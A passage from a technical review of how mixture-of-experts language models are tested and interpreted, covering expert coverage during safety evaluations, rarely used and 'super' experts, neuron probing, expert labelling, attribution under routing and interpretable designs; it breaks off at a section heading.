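Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, studied 13 open MoE models on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and general knowledge. For each token in a model's answer, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the choice of that token, taking the expert's routing weight into account. They counted a neuron as activated if it was among the top 0.1 per cent in its layer, and an expert as activated if it contained at least one such neuron. This criterion is stricter than counting every expert the router selected. Even so, samples of benchmark questions typically activated more than 90 per cent of the experts. Because that share has little room to rise, it is of little use for comparing the breadth of different tests.

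A narrow test can also exercise most experts. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) recorded which experts ran while two models labelled 500 online comments for toxicity, threats and similar categories. On average, the task used all but 7.8 of the 128 experts in each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B (94 per cent) and all but 0.5 of the 32 in each layer of gpt-oss-20b (98 per cent).

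The frequencies look much less reassuring. The test came to about 76,500 tokens for Qwen, so an even load would have given each expert about 4,800 tokens. But the least-used half of the experts received only 5.8 per cent of the router's assignments. In a typical layer, the busiest expert received 5.2 per cent, against an even share of 0.8 per cent.

The usual measure of load balance, the excess load on the busiest expert, does not reveal which experts are neglected. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) points out that this measure reaches its maximum when every token selects the same expert, however the router distributes the remaining choices.

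Work on quantisation gives some idea of how many tokens an expert needs. Developers often run sample text through a model to decide how to round its parameters, and some experts may receive too few tokens from the sample. According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026), some rounding methods need at least as many tokens per expert as there are numbers in the expert's input vector, which is 3,584 in K3. If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would receive that many from about 200,000 tokens of text, but an expert with a hundredth of the even share would need 20 million. This standard applies to rounding, and nobody has established a similar one for safety tests.

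More varied text tends to reach more experts. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which describes a medical model, reached nearly all of the model's experts by combining prompts from many fields with the model's own answers. But an average score may not show the improvement. In a small experiment in *QuantaSpike* (2026), a more diverse sample reached more experts during quantisation, but the finished model's perplexity did not change.

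### Why neurons tell more than experts

Ying and colleagues found that the share of activated neurons distinguishes between tests much better than the share of activated experts.

| Model | HumanEval (164 coding problems) | GSM8K (1,319 maths problems) | MMLU (4,000 general questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2.6% | 6.3% | 24.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.7% | 4.4% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 2.7% | 6.3% | 35.4% |

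MMLU scores highest partly because it has the most questions, but variety matters too. In a separate comparison, 600 questions from three subject areas activated about as many neurons as 900 from a single area.

The measure is useful for comparing two tests of one model, as long as the cut-off stays the same. It does not show that MMLU leaves 76 per cent of Qwen3-235B untested, because neurons outside the top 0.1 per cent also contribute to the answer. The share counted as exercised also depends heavily on the cut-off. For the same model and test, it is 21.4 per cent with a cut-off of 0.08 per cent and 33.7 per cent with one of 0.2 per cent.

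Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, provide further evidence that expert counts are too coarse a measure. They ranked the neurons in six models by how much they contributed to chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and selected the top 6.25 per cent for each domain. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74 per cent of the selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared only 15 to 24 per cent. These neurons were spread over experts that also served other domains. A mathematics test can therefore run an expert thousands of times while barely using its neurons that matter for medicine.

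The format of the questions also affects which neurons the model selects. Two sets of multiple-choice questions shared 67 per cent of their selected neurons on average, and two sets of tasks with written answers shared 61 per cent. Multiple-choice and written tasks on similar content shared only 35 per cent. An examiner who checks for dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions alone may therefore miss many of the neurons the model uses when it writes instructions.

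### Why no test can cover the combinations

The number of possible sets of 16 experts in one layer of K3 is

$$\binom{896}{16} = \frac{896!}{16!\; 880!} \approx 7 \times 10^{33}.$$

A ten-million-token test can show at most ten million of these. A test can feasibly cover smaller groups, as the next table shows, assuming that the load is even and choices are independent.

| Group within one layer | Number possible | Average appearances in a million tokens |
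|---|---|---|
| One expert | 896 | 17,900 |
| Two experts | 401,000 | 300 |
| Three experts | 119 million | 4.7 |
| All sixteen | 7 × 10³³ | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁸ |

An examiner could report how many pairs of experts ran together, although even a large test will miss some pairs because routing is uneven.

The choices also combine across layers. Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (*Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026) recorded the highest-scoring expert for each token in each of the 24 layers of a small model with 16 experts per layer. Such a model has about 10²⁹ possible paths, or sequences of experts. In 7.18 million tokens they found 6.26 million different paths, so most tokens took a path that no other token took. A longer text would probably have revealed many more.

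These numbers overstate the problem, because a new combination of well-tested experts produces only a new sum of familiar outputs. Later layers can still respond to that sum in unexpected ways, but the model does not have 7 × 10³³ unrelated behaviours in each layer.

A model may also not need many paths to perform well on average. Gu and colleagues restricted one model to the 500 paths most common early in its training, then continued training it. It averaged 48.9 per cent on eight benchmarks, against 48.7 per cent without the restriction. The model used a modified router and had most of its training left in which to adapt, so this does not prove that an ordinary model's rare paths are unimportant.

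### An expert needed once in a million tokens

If the router selects a particular expert for one token in a million, a million-token test has about a 37 per cent chance of never using that expert ((1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37).

| Tokens in the test | Chance that the expert never runs |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |
| 10 million | 0.005% |

K3 has 82,432 routed experts in its 92 MoE layers. If 1 per cent of them were used this rarely, a million-token test would miss about 300.

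The calculation treats each token as a separate draw, which understates the chance of missing the expert. Unusual tokens tend to come in clumps, since a text in a rare language has hundreds of them in a row. Suppose the expert runs on 100 tokens of one document and then not again for 100 million tokens. Its average rate is still one in a million, but a million-token test now has about a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Many short texts on different subjects are therefore better than a few long ones.

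Rarely used experts could hold behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs.

### What dense models share

A dense model's parameter coverage reaches 100 per cent after one word, so it does not measure how well a test has examined the model. A neuron that responds strongly only to a rare chemical name contributes little when the model processes other texts, and a test without that name will not show what the neuron does. Dense models, like mixture-of-experts models, also have too many combinations to test exhaustively. If each of the 14,336 neurons in one feed-forward block of Mistral 7B is either active or inactive, the number of possible patterns has more than 4,300 digits.

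The MoE design makes the problem worse because a test gives no evidence about an expert that never runs. If a faulty download scrambled that expert's weights, the score would stay the same. Similar damage to a dense model's feed-forward block would affect every token and probably show up quickly.

On the other hand, the router's choices are an exact record of which blocks ran, and logging them takes little compute. To get a similar record for a dense model, an examiner has to measure its neurons' activations and choose a cut-off for calling them active.

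### Whether usage identifies the experts that matter

If the most-used experts were also the most important, an examiner could concentrate on them and worry less about the rest. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether they are, using what they call a causal audit of expert importance on three small MoE models: OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

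They compared experts by ablation, which means switching off a part of the model and measuring what changes:

1. Choose a usage statistic, such as how often each expert runs, and calculate it for every expert over a collection of Wikipedia text.
2. Pick a token and list the routed experts that run for it in one layer.
3. Switch off the expert with the highest value of the statistic, and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token.
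4. Restore it, switch off the expert with the lowest value, and measure again.
5. Subtract the second result from the first, and repeat for 200 tokens.

If the statistic identifies important experts, the difference should be reliably positive. Engmann and colleagues tried four statistics at five layers of each model, making 60 comparisons. They expressed each result as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation. The table summarises their published results, with each statistic's average calculated from its 15 comparisons.

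| Statistic | Positive results out of 15 | Average d | Highest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the expert runs | 10 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Size of its output | 14 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Average routing weight when it runs | 8 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Variability of its output | 12 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

None of the 60 results passed both of the study's statistical tests after correction for the number of comparisons. If the differences followed a bell curve, even the highest d, 0.22, would mean that the statistic picked the more important expert only about 59 per cent of the time.

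Of the 60 results, 44 are positive, although Engmann and colleagues describe the signs as inconsistent. The size and variability of an expert's output may therefore carry a little information, but far too little for judging a single expert. There is less evidence of this for frequency of use.

As a control, they ranked the experts by their routing weights for the token in question instead of by an average over many tokens. This gave a d of 0.23 in the last layer of OLMoE, which they treat as proof that their method can detect a real effect. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the result passed only one of the two statistical tests at the corrected level. They dismissed the 0.22 in the table as noise for the same reason.

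The audit only compares experts that are already running for the same token, so it measures how much an expert matters each time it runs. An expert that matters less per run can still matter more in total if it runs a thousand times as often. The study covers one kind of text, and its models all have 60 or more small experts per layer, so the results may not apply to a model such as Mixtral, which has eight large ones.

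One likely reason for the weak results is that the experts in a layer can often make up for one another. In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues switched off up to seven of the eight experts running for a token, starting with the highest-weighted. In the five early and middle layers they tested, removing seven raised the average loss by at most 0.083, which corresponds to a relative drop of about 8 per cent in the probability of the correct token.

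In the last layer, the loss rose by 0.431 on average, but the median rise was below 0.02 because the increase was concentrated in a minority of tokens. For the worst-affected 5 per cent, the loss rose by at least 2.6, so the correct token had less than a thirteenth of its former probability. An examiner who reports only the average or the median would miss these large increases.

### Little-used experts that the whole model depends on

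A model can depend heavily on a few experts that the router does not use especially often. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) switched off three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model's score on MATH-500 fell from 88 to 1.4 per cent, and it repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Switching off three random experts had almost no effect. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten such experts cut the score from 97.6 to 4 per cent.

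These "super experts" produce extremely large values, mainly when they process the first token of a text. Later tokens then direct much of their attention to that first token, and the model's attention stops working properly if they can't. Aleksandrov and colleagues found that Qwen's router sends each of its three super experts between 0.1 and 1.3 times as many tokens as an even split would. When they removed the least-used half of the experts from two versions of the model with specially trained prompts, neither version gave a readable answer. Both recovered most of their accuracy when the researchers kept the three super experts and removed others instead.

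Not every MoE model has super experts. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) reports two among the 1,664 routed experts of DeepSeek-V2-Lite but none in OLMoE or Moonlight. The causal audit covered five layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not the two layers that contain its super experts, so it could not have detected them.

Tests do exercise super experts, because these experts act at the start of almost every text. But they show that an expert's low use is not evidence that it is unimportant. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which removing the least-used quarter of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts reduced performance on mathematics benchmarks by more than 10 per cent. This kind of concentration is not unique to MoE, since dense models also have a few individual weights on which the whole model depends, as Su and colleagues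 note.

### What a coverage report should contain

The comment-labelling test provides enough data for a partial example. The right-hand column uses the measurements that Aleksandrov and colleagues made on Qwen.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version and mode | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 |
| Test material | 500 comments in one labelling task, about 76,500 tokens including instructions and answers |
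| Experts that never ran | About 374 of 6,144 (6%) |
| Assignments to the least-used half | 5.8% (even share: 50%) |
| Assignments to the busiest expert | 5.2% in a typical layer (even share: 0.8%) |
| Pairs of experts that ran together | Not reported |
| Share of neurons activated, with the cut-off | Not reported |
| Effect of switching off rarely used experts | Measured for groups of experts, not one at a time |

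The version matters because, according to *DBES* (2026), the "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B use their experts differently. A report should also give separate figures for instructions, questions and answers. In the comment test, Qwen's routing was noticeably more uneven for the comments alone than for the whole text, so the standard instructions made the coverage look better than it was. Results by subject, language and question format would reveal similar gaps.

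For experts that never ran, the report can give an upper limit on how often they would run. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For 76,500 tokens, that limit is one token in 25,500. The real limit is higher because neighbouring tokens are not independent. It also applies only to similar comments, since an expert that never ran on these might run constantly on computer code.

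The examiner can then look for text that activates the neglected experts. It usually takes the least work to run the model on a large, varied collection of documents, log the routing, and write new test questions based on the documents that use those experts most.

High coverage does not show that a model is safe. A test made up of recipes might run every expert in a layer thousands of times without revealing how the model responds to a request for help with a weapon. An unused expert does not show that a model is dangerous either, since it may process a language that the test left out. A coverage report records which parts of the model ran, so the examiner still has to judge whether the test included the right questions.

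## Judging whether these models are easier to interpret than dense ones

A routing log shows which experts ran, but not what they computed. There is evidence that, for a given concept, researchers are more likely to find a single neuron that responds to it in an MoE model than in a dense one. Some researchers argue more broadly that it is easier to find out what MoE models compute, but nobody has shown that a large MoE model as a whole is easier to understand. Routing also makes some standard methods less reliable.

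### Why sparse routing might reduce superposition

A dense model computes every neuron for every token, although most concepts are absent from most tokens. A neuron reserved for one rare concept would take as much computation as any other but almost never be useful. Superposition avoids this waste by letting concepts that seldom occur together share neurons.

An MoE model does no arithmetic for experts that do not run, so keeping a rarely useful neuron takes less compute than in a dense model. The router also sends different tokens to different experts, and features in separate experts cannot interfere with each other inside those experts. Both effects should weaken the pressure towards superposition.

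However, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) points out that unrelated concepts can share an expert with little downside because they rarely occur together. An MoE model could therefore have cleaner neurons and still have experts that each do several unrelated things.

### Superposition in toy models

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the argument on very small networks. Each input is a list of numbers, one per feature, most of which are usually zero. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to rebuild it. In the MoE version, a router picks the experts for each input, and each expert has its own small set of dimensions.

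The main comparison used 100 features and 20 dimensions. The dense network used all 20 dimensions together. The MoE networks divided them among four, ten or twenty experts. For a single network or expert, the measure of superposition is

$$\text{features per dimension} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_i \lVert W_i \rVert^2,$$

where m is the number of dimensions and W_i is the direction that represents feature i. A fully represented feature has a direction of length about 1 and adds 1 to the sum, while an ignored feature adds nothing. An expert that fully represents eight features in five dimensions scores 1.6, and any score above 1 indicates superposition.

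In this experiment, the dense network had the highest superposition score. The MoE networks' scores were closer to 1 and fell as the number of experts rose. But the MoE networks rebuilt their inputs somewhat less accurately than the dense network at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed with more experts.

The trend across the three MoE networks is less certain than the difference between them and the dense network. Chaudhari and colleagues combine the experts' scores by weighting them by usage and dividing by the number of experts that run. They describe the usage weights as averages of the router's weights, which already sum to one. If that description is accurate, the division alone lowers the scores of the networks with ten and twenty experts, which run two and five at a time. It does not change the score of the four-expert network, which runs only one.

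In dense toy networks, a slight change in how rare or important a feature is can cause an abrupt switch from not representing it to giving it a dimension of its own or putting it in superposition. Chaudhari and colleagues reproduced these sharp phase changes in dense networks with two or three features, but the transitions were mostly gradual in networks with more than one expert. When each feature was absent between about 48 and 70 per cent of the time, several MoE networks showed a mixture of all three outcomes. A researcher therefore cannot predict from a feature's rarity alone how an expert will represent it.

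The study uses "monosemantic" to mean that features overlap little, not that each neuron represents one concept. Two features can be at right angles and still each be spread over several neurons. In a larger experiment with ten experts per network and ordinary random starting values, 461 of 1,000 experts represented no feature monosemantically by that definition.

### Probing neurons in real models

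Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for single-concept neurons in six MoE and six dense language models. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of the typesetting language LaTeX, 20 elements of computer code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit. Their method, k-sparse probing, measures how well k neurons can identify a concept. (This k is unrelated to the number of experts that run.) It works as follows:

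1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of which are examples of the concept, such as tokens inside a code comment.
2. For an MoE model, keep only the tokens that the router sent to the expert under test.
3. Find the k neurons whose average activity differs most between examples and non-examples.
4. Train a simple classifier on those neurons, using three quarters of the tokens.
5. Test it on the remaining quarter. The F1 score combines the share of its positive answers that are right with the share of true examples that it finds.
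6. Repeat for every layer, and for every expert in an MoE model, and report the best score.

The researchers tried values of k from 1 to 64. If one neuron does as well as 64, the model probably has a neuron largely devoted to the concept.

In the MoE models, a single neuron often came close to the best possible score, while dense models usually needed more than one. The gap between the two types was widest when only one neuron was used, and it appeared in all four groups of concepts.

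Most of the comparisons matched models by active parameters, which left the MoE models much larger in total. Herbst and colleagues therefore also compared OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same developer. Both have about 7 billion parameters in total, but OLMoE uses only about 1 billion per token. OLMoE still scored clearly higher.

Models with sparser routing also did better. Mixtral, which runs 25 per cent of its experts, scored below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 6 per cent. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the industry's move towards sparser models is making them more monosemantic, although they do not claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

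### Where the probing test favours MoE models

The probes are tested only on tokens that the router has already sent to the expert, which can raise the F1 score even if the neurons carry no relevant information. Suppose that 95 per cent of the test tokens reaching one expert come from code comments. A classifier that labels every token a comment would have an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on the balanced sample used for a dense model. The test also excludes comment tokens sent to other experts, so a high score does not show that the expert's neuron detects comments in general.

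Picking the best expert also favours mixture-of-experts models, because they have more candidates and some will do well by luck, especially on small samples. OLMoE has 1,024 experts, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an expert with an even share of the load receives about 312 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves 78 for the test. If all 6,144 experts had probes that were right 90 per cent of the time, one or two of them would probably get all 78 tokens right. With equally accurate probes, a dense model with 36 layers and 1,250 test tokens per layer would have a best score of only about 92 per cent.

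This also weakens the link with sparser routing. Mixtral has 256 candidate experts, OLMoE 1,024 and Qwen3-30B-A3B 6,144, so the sparser models have more chances to produce an expert that stands out by luck. Mixtral also has much wider experts than the others and was the only model the researchers ran at eight bits.

The study's controls only partly address these objections. Testing on held-out tokens prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising its training examples, but Herbst and colleagues do not describe retesting the winning expert on a further sample. They also choose the best layer in dense models, although from far fewer candidates. The OLMo comparison makes total size an unlikely explanation, but it uses the same filtering and selection. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a "coarse filter" and treat this as part of what they want to measure.

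A fairer test would choose the expert on one sample and score it on another. It would also probe the dense model on the same filtered tokens, and count a concept token as a miss if it never reaches the expert.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides some support from a test with a different design. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the neuron in the first six layers that best detected the phrase, then checked whether the text that activated that neuron most strongly contained it. For comparison, they tested a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward block using a large set of features, few of them active at once.

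| Model | Units tested | Phrases found in the top text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (dense) | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (MoE) | Neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B (dense) | Transcoder features | 75.6% |

A lopsided sample cannot produce this result the way it can raise an F1 score. But Gemma 4 has about 90,000 routed neurons in each layer and Gemma 3 4B has 10,240, so the MoE model again offers many more candidates. Having more neurons helps someone looking for a particular concept, but it does not show that the average neuron is easier to understand, which matters more to someone who wants to know everything a model contains.

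### Labels for whole experts

If an expert's neurons each respond to only a few concepts and the router sends it related tokens, a short description might cover the whole expert. Herbst and colleagues tested this on about 1,100 experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B.

They ran two million tokens of text through each model in 32-token extracts. For each expert, they kept the 40 extracts with its largest single contributions to the residual stream, measured as the length of its output multiplied by its routing weight. A language model read 20 of these extracts, along with the tokens that the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. A scoring model then used the label to tell ten of the other 20 extracts from ten for other experts in the same layer. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8.

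The researchers also inspected some experts by hand, and a high score did not always mean that the label was right.

| Expert | Automatic label (shortened) | F1 score | What closer inspection found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 17 | Closes LaTeX mathematical environments | 1.00 | Continues and closes nested notation |
| OLMoE, layer 14, expert 59 | Mechanics and characters of role-playing games | 0.82 | Completes game terms, often after common words such as "and" |
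| OLMoE, layer 9, expert 60 | Names from non-Western cultures | 0.88 | Responds to letter patterns, including "uru" in "GuruFocus.com" |
| Qwen3, layer 24, expert 76 | Philosophical, legal or logical propositions | 0.30 | Responds to explanations on any subject |
| OLMoE, layer 15, expert 10 | Verbs of achievement and overcoming | 0.18 | Responds to ordinary verbs too |

The scoring test took all its positive examples from the expert's 40 strongest extracts. An average OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the two million tokens, so its label may describe those extracts but not most of the tokens it processes. Shabalin and Piotrowski found this pattern in the neurons of a dense model. The neurons were about as easy to describe as transcoder features at their highest activations, but noticeably harder to describe over their whole activation range.

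Herbst and colleagues then tested whether the labels predict what an expert does in new text. A language model used the labels to write 20 test cases for each of 30 OLMoE experts, which the researchers checked by hand. For example, in "the elephant in the room", the expert being tested should run on the second "the" and make "room" more likely. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that raised the target word's score most, and it often ranked first.

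Ranking first is good evidence for an expert's label, but ranking in the top eight is weaker evidence because only eight experts run, and any of them that favours the word even slightly will qualify. On test cases written for other experts, the expert did not run 80 per cent of the time. This does not show that the control succeeded, because an expert chosen at random would not run 87.5 per cent of the time. The test also measures only what an expert adds directly to the final scores, not the effect of switching it off.

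Herbst and colleagues conclude from the labels that experts specialize in narrow operations, such as closing LaTeX brackets, rather than broad fields such as biology. To support this, they grouped the vocabulary by meaning and form, then scored how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from the average for its layer, from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). The LaTeX expert scored 0.05 with ten broad groups and 0.35 with 5,000 narrow ones. Lasy and colleagues instead find that each expert serves many unrelated features.

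This increase is weaker evidence than it looks. Merging narrow groups into broad ones hides differences, so almost any expert that differs from the average will score higher with finer groups. The labels show that many experts have a recognisable role in the text where they contribute most. An examiner can use the labels to decide which experts to test first, but should not assume that a label covers everything an expert does.

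### Functions spread over experts and layers

The experts' outputs are added together in the residual stream, where features from different experts can still overlap. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that this superposition between experts is possible. Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons that matter for one subject are spread across experts that also serve other subjects. A label for one expert therefore describes only part of a function.

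Shared experts are a further complication. Shabalin and Piotrowski estimated how much each expert in Gemma 4 26B-A4B influenced the output for 23 short prompts. One or two routed experts usually accounted for most of the routed experts' influence in a layer, which would help an examiner. But in most layers the shared expert had at least as much influence as all the routed ones combined, though they caution that a flaw in their method may partly explain this balance. They describe the shared expert's neurons as largely polysemantic.

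An examiner also cannot fully explain an expert's selection by looking only at the previous layer. Li, Tahara and Sei (2026), in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, predicted OLMoE's router scores from the experts chosen earlier. The choices in the previous layer explained 60 per cent of the variation in scores, and those in the previous eleven layers explained 67 per cent. The additional layers therefore carry extra information, but this doesn't show that earlier choices cause later ones.

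Scale makes the largest models harder to interpret. Kimi K3 has 82,432 routed experts with roughly 3,000 neurons each, or about 250 million neurons in total. An automatic method that mislabelled 5 per cent of the experts would produce about 4,100 wrong labels. Herbst and colleagues lacked the computing resources to include models as large as DeepSeek-V3. They expect their results to hold for such models because the routing is similarly sparse, but nobody has tested this yet.

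### Attribution when experts can switch

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of a model contributed to an output. The direct way is to change one part at a time and rerun the model each time, which is slow when there are thousands of parts. Many methods therefore use gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change, and assume that a larger change has a proportional effect.

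Routing breaks this assumption. In the earlier four-expert example, the gradient for expert 3's score is zero until that expert replaces expert 2, so the gradient can't be used to predict the jump in the output.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much error this causes. They replaced experts in up to three layers of two MoE models and predicted how the model's preference between two answers would change. The table gives the average error of a strong gradient-based method on 24 questions, in the units of the model's raw scores.

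| Later layers | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Free to choose different experts | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| Held to their original experts | 0.0002 | 0.0014 |

Holding the later experts fixed removed about 99 per cent of the error, while the real effects stayed over 90 per cent as large on average. The method was therefore accurate as long as the experts did not switch. Taking gradients at 20 points along the change instead of five barely reduced the error.

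Xu and colleagues developed a correction that estimates the effect twice, once with later choices free and once with them fixed, and adds the difference to a gradient-based prediction. The correction reduced the prediction's error by 60 to 63 per cent on Qwen and by 22 to 47 per cent on Gemma. In a test on Qwen to pick the five most influential of 32 expert combinations, it found 79 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent for the gradient method. But it currently takes more computation than running the altered model, so an examiner with a short list of experts should test each one directly.

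The examiner still has to decide whether routing in later layers may change during the test. Letting it change shows what would happen if someone removed or replaced the expert, while holding it fixed isolates the effect that does not depend on rerouting. A report should state which test the examiner used, because the results can differ.

Researchers face the same choice when they build attribution graphs, which map how features lead to an output. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers build them for a dense model by replacing its feed-forward blocks with transcoders and freezing the non-linear parts at their values for one prompt. In an MoE model, they would also have to freeze or model the selection of experts. If they freeze it, the graph is reliable only for changes that leave the same experts selected.

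### Which tools carry over unchanged

The residual stream has the same width and position no matter which experts run, so tools that only read it or add to it work on MoE models just as they do on dense ones.

| Tool | What it does | Change needed for an MoE model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Tests whether the stream contains a given concept | None |
| SAE on the residual stream | Splits the stream into features | None |
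| Logit lens | Converts a vector in the stream into likely next tokens | None |
| Steering | Adds a direction to the stream to alter behaviour | None |
| Ablation | Switches off a part | Decide whether later experts may switch |
| Transcoder | Imitates a feed-forward block | Must imitate the router and all its experts |
| Gradient-based attribution | Estimates the effect of a change | Must allow for switches, or freeze them |

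Lasy and colleagues used SAEs in this way on gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. For gpt-oss-20b, the SAE features predicted which experts the router would choose with an average F1 score of 0.73. These tools make an MoE model about as easy to study as a dense one, but the model's division into experts doesn't make them more useful.

Transcoders transfer less well to mixture-of-experts models. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, and a typical transcoder for a model of that size has about 262,000 features, only twice as many. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders on such a layer, the standard version's features matched only 26 per cent of the neurons. Initialising the features from the neurons raised this to 44 per cent. They doubt that a transcoder is worth training unless it is far larger than the layer it imitates.

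### Models designed to be interpretable

Some researchers change the architecture to make its parts easier to interpret from the start. Monet (2025) builds SAE-style feature-splitting into MoE training. It also greatly increases the number of experts, so that a developer can edit a capability by controlling which experts run. MoE-X (2025) uses wide experts in which few neurons are active at once, and a router that takes this sparsity into account.

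*A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) proposes giving the routers a small shared memory that the experts cannot read. Every layer adds to this memory, and a researcher can calculate exactly how much each addition affected a later choice of experts. Removing the memory's influence changed the chosen pair of experts in 88 per cent of decisions in one small model and 70 per cent in another. The memory adds less than 1 per cent to the computation, but it does not record influences that reach the router through the ordinary residual stream.

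*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) limits where each expert can write. In a standard MoE layer, each expert can change every number in the token's vector, so the experts' changes overlap. In a Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE) layer, every expert reads the whole vector but writes only to its own part of the output. The final model has 768 experts per layer, of which 38 run, and each controls a single number, or coordinate.

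To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate from 20 passages that activated it strongly, then rated how well the description fitted another 20. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so the researchers corrected the rating r using q, the rating for a description borrowed from another coordinate:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{r - q}{1 - q}$$

For the standard MoE model, r was 0.63 and q was 0.495, which gives 0.27. MoWE had a slightly lower r of 0.60, but its q was only 0.16, which gives 0.52.

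| | Dense | MoWE | Standard MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 104 million | 274 million | 364 million |
| Multiply-and-add steps per token | 133.2 million | 133.4 million | 137.8 million |
| Loss on test text (lower is better) | 2.452 | 2.417 | 2.220 |
| Specificity of output coordinates | 0.375 | 0.523 | 0.268 |
| Specificity of SAE features | 0.489 | 0.556 | – |

The standard MoE model's coordinates were less readable than the dense model's, so sparse routing alone does not make every part of a model easier to read. This is consistent with the probing results, which concern neurons inside the experts, before the experts' outputs are combined.

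MoWE's coordinates can also be used to change its behaviour. The researchers built a detector from 15 coordinates to recognise requests for help making explosives, and changed seven others whenever it fired. The model's next token then matched the start of a refusal for 99 of 100 hazardous requests and 9 of 100 harmless ones. The requests followed fixed templates, and the test did not examine the rest of the reply, so this is only early evidence that such controls could work.

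The readability results come from one small model of each type, trained on science and computer code. At this scale, standard MoE reduced loss by 0.232 relative to the dense model, and MoWE reduced it by 0.035, about 15 per cent as much. Part of the gap may come from the standard model's extra parameters and slightly greater computation. But on these figures, a developer who adopted MoWE would give up most of the quality gain that makes MoE attractive.

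## Finding out what individual experts do

An examiner checking whether an expert handles chemistry can look at which tokens it receives, what leads the router to choose it, or what it adds to the layer's output. Researchers have tried all three methods, sometimes on the same model. Some conclude that specialisation is largely an illusion, while others have found an expert that works mainly on Java code.

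### Counting tokens by subject

The simplest method needs only a routing log and a collection of text labeled by subject. Researchers often use the Pile, a public collection that combines named sources such as GitHub (computer code) and PubMed (medical papers). They run the text through the model and count how many of each expert's tokens come from each source.

Jiang and colleagues did this for Mixtral. As Lasy and colleagues recount, they found little difference between sources and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. Lasy and colleagues then repeated the test on gpt-oss-20b, using about ten million tokens from 16 sources. They calculated each expert's preference for a source:

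$$\text{preference} = \frac{\text{source's share of the expert's tokens}}{\text{source's share of all tokens}}$$

If code makes up 10 per cent of the text but 15 per cent of an expert's tokens, the expert's preference for code is 1.5. If each source of text had its own experts, most preferences would be near zero and a few would be very high. In the three layers examined, most preferences were close to 1, although a few experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers.

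Load balancing limits an expert's preference for any one topic. With an even load, each Mixtral expert processes a quarter of all tokens, so an expert that received every token of code would have a preference of only 4. The limit is 8 in gpt-oss-20b and 16 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mixtral's few large experts therefore had little room to specialise by topic.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suggest another reason in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*. They think Mistral AI probably built Mixtral by sparse upcycling, which starts every expert as a copy of the feed-forward block in a trained dense model, but they do not test this. They also point out that the developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 found that different domains use clearly different experts, so Mixtral's result does not hold for every model.

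*SAE Interprets MoE* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses of counting. Researchers choose the subjects in advance, so a count cannot reveal a division of labour they did not think of. The labels are broad, and each covers a whole document, although the router works token by token. In a mathematics problem about a shopping trip, for example, many words have little to do with mathematics. A count also treats an expert with 2 per cent of the routing weight the same as one with 50 per cent.

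### The "Standing Committee"

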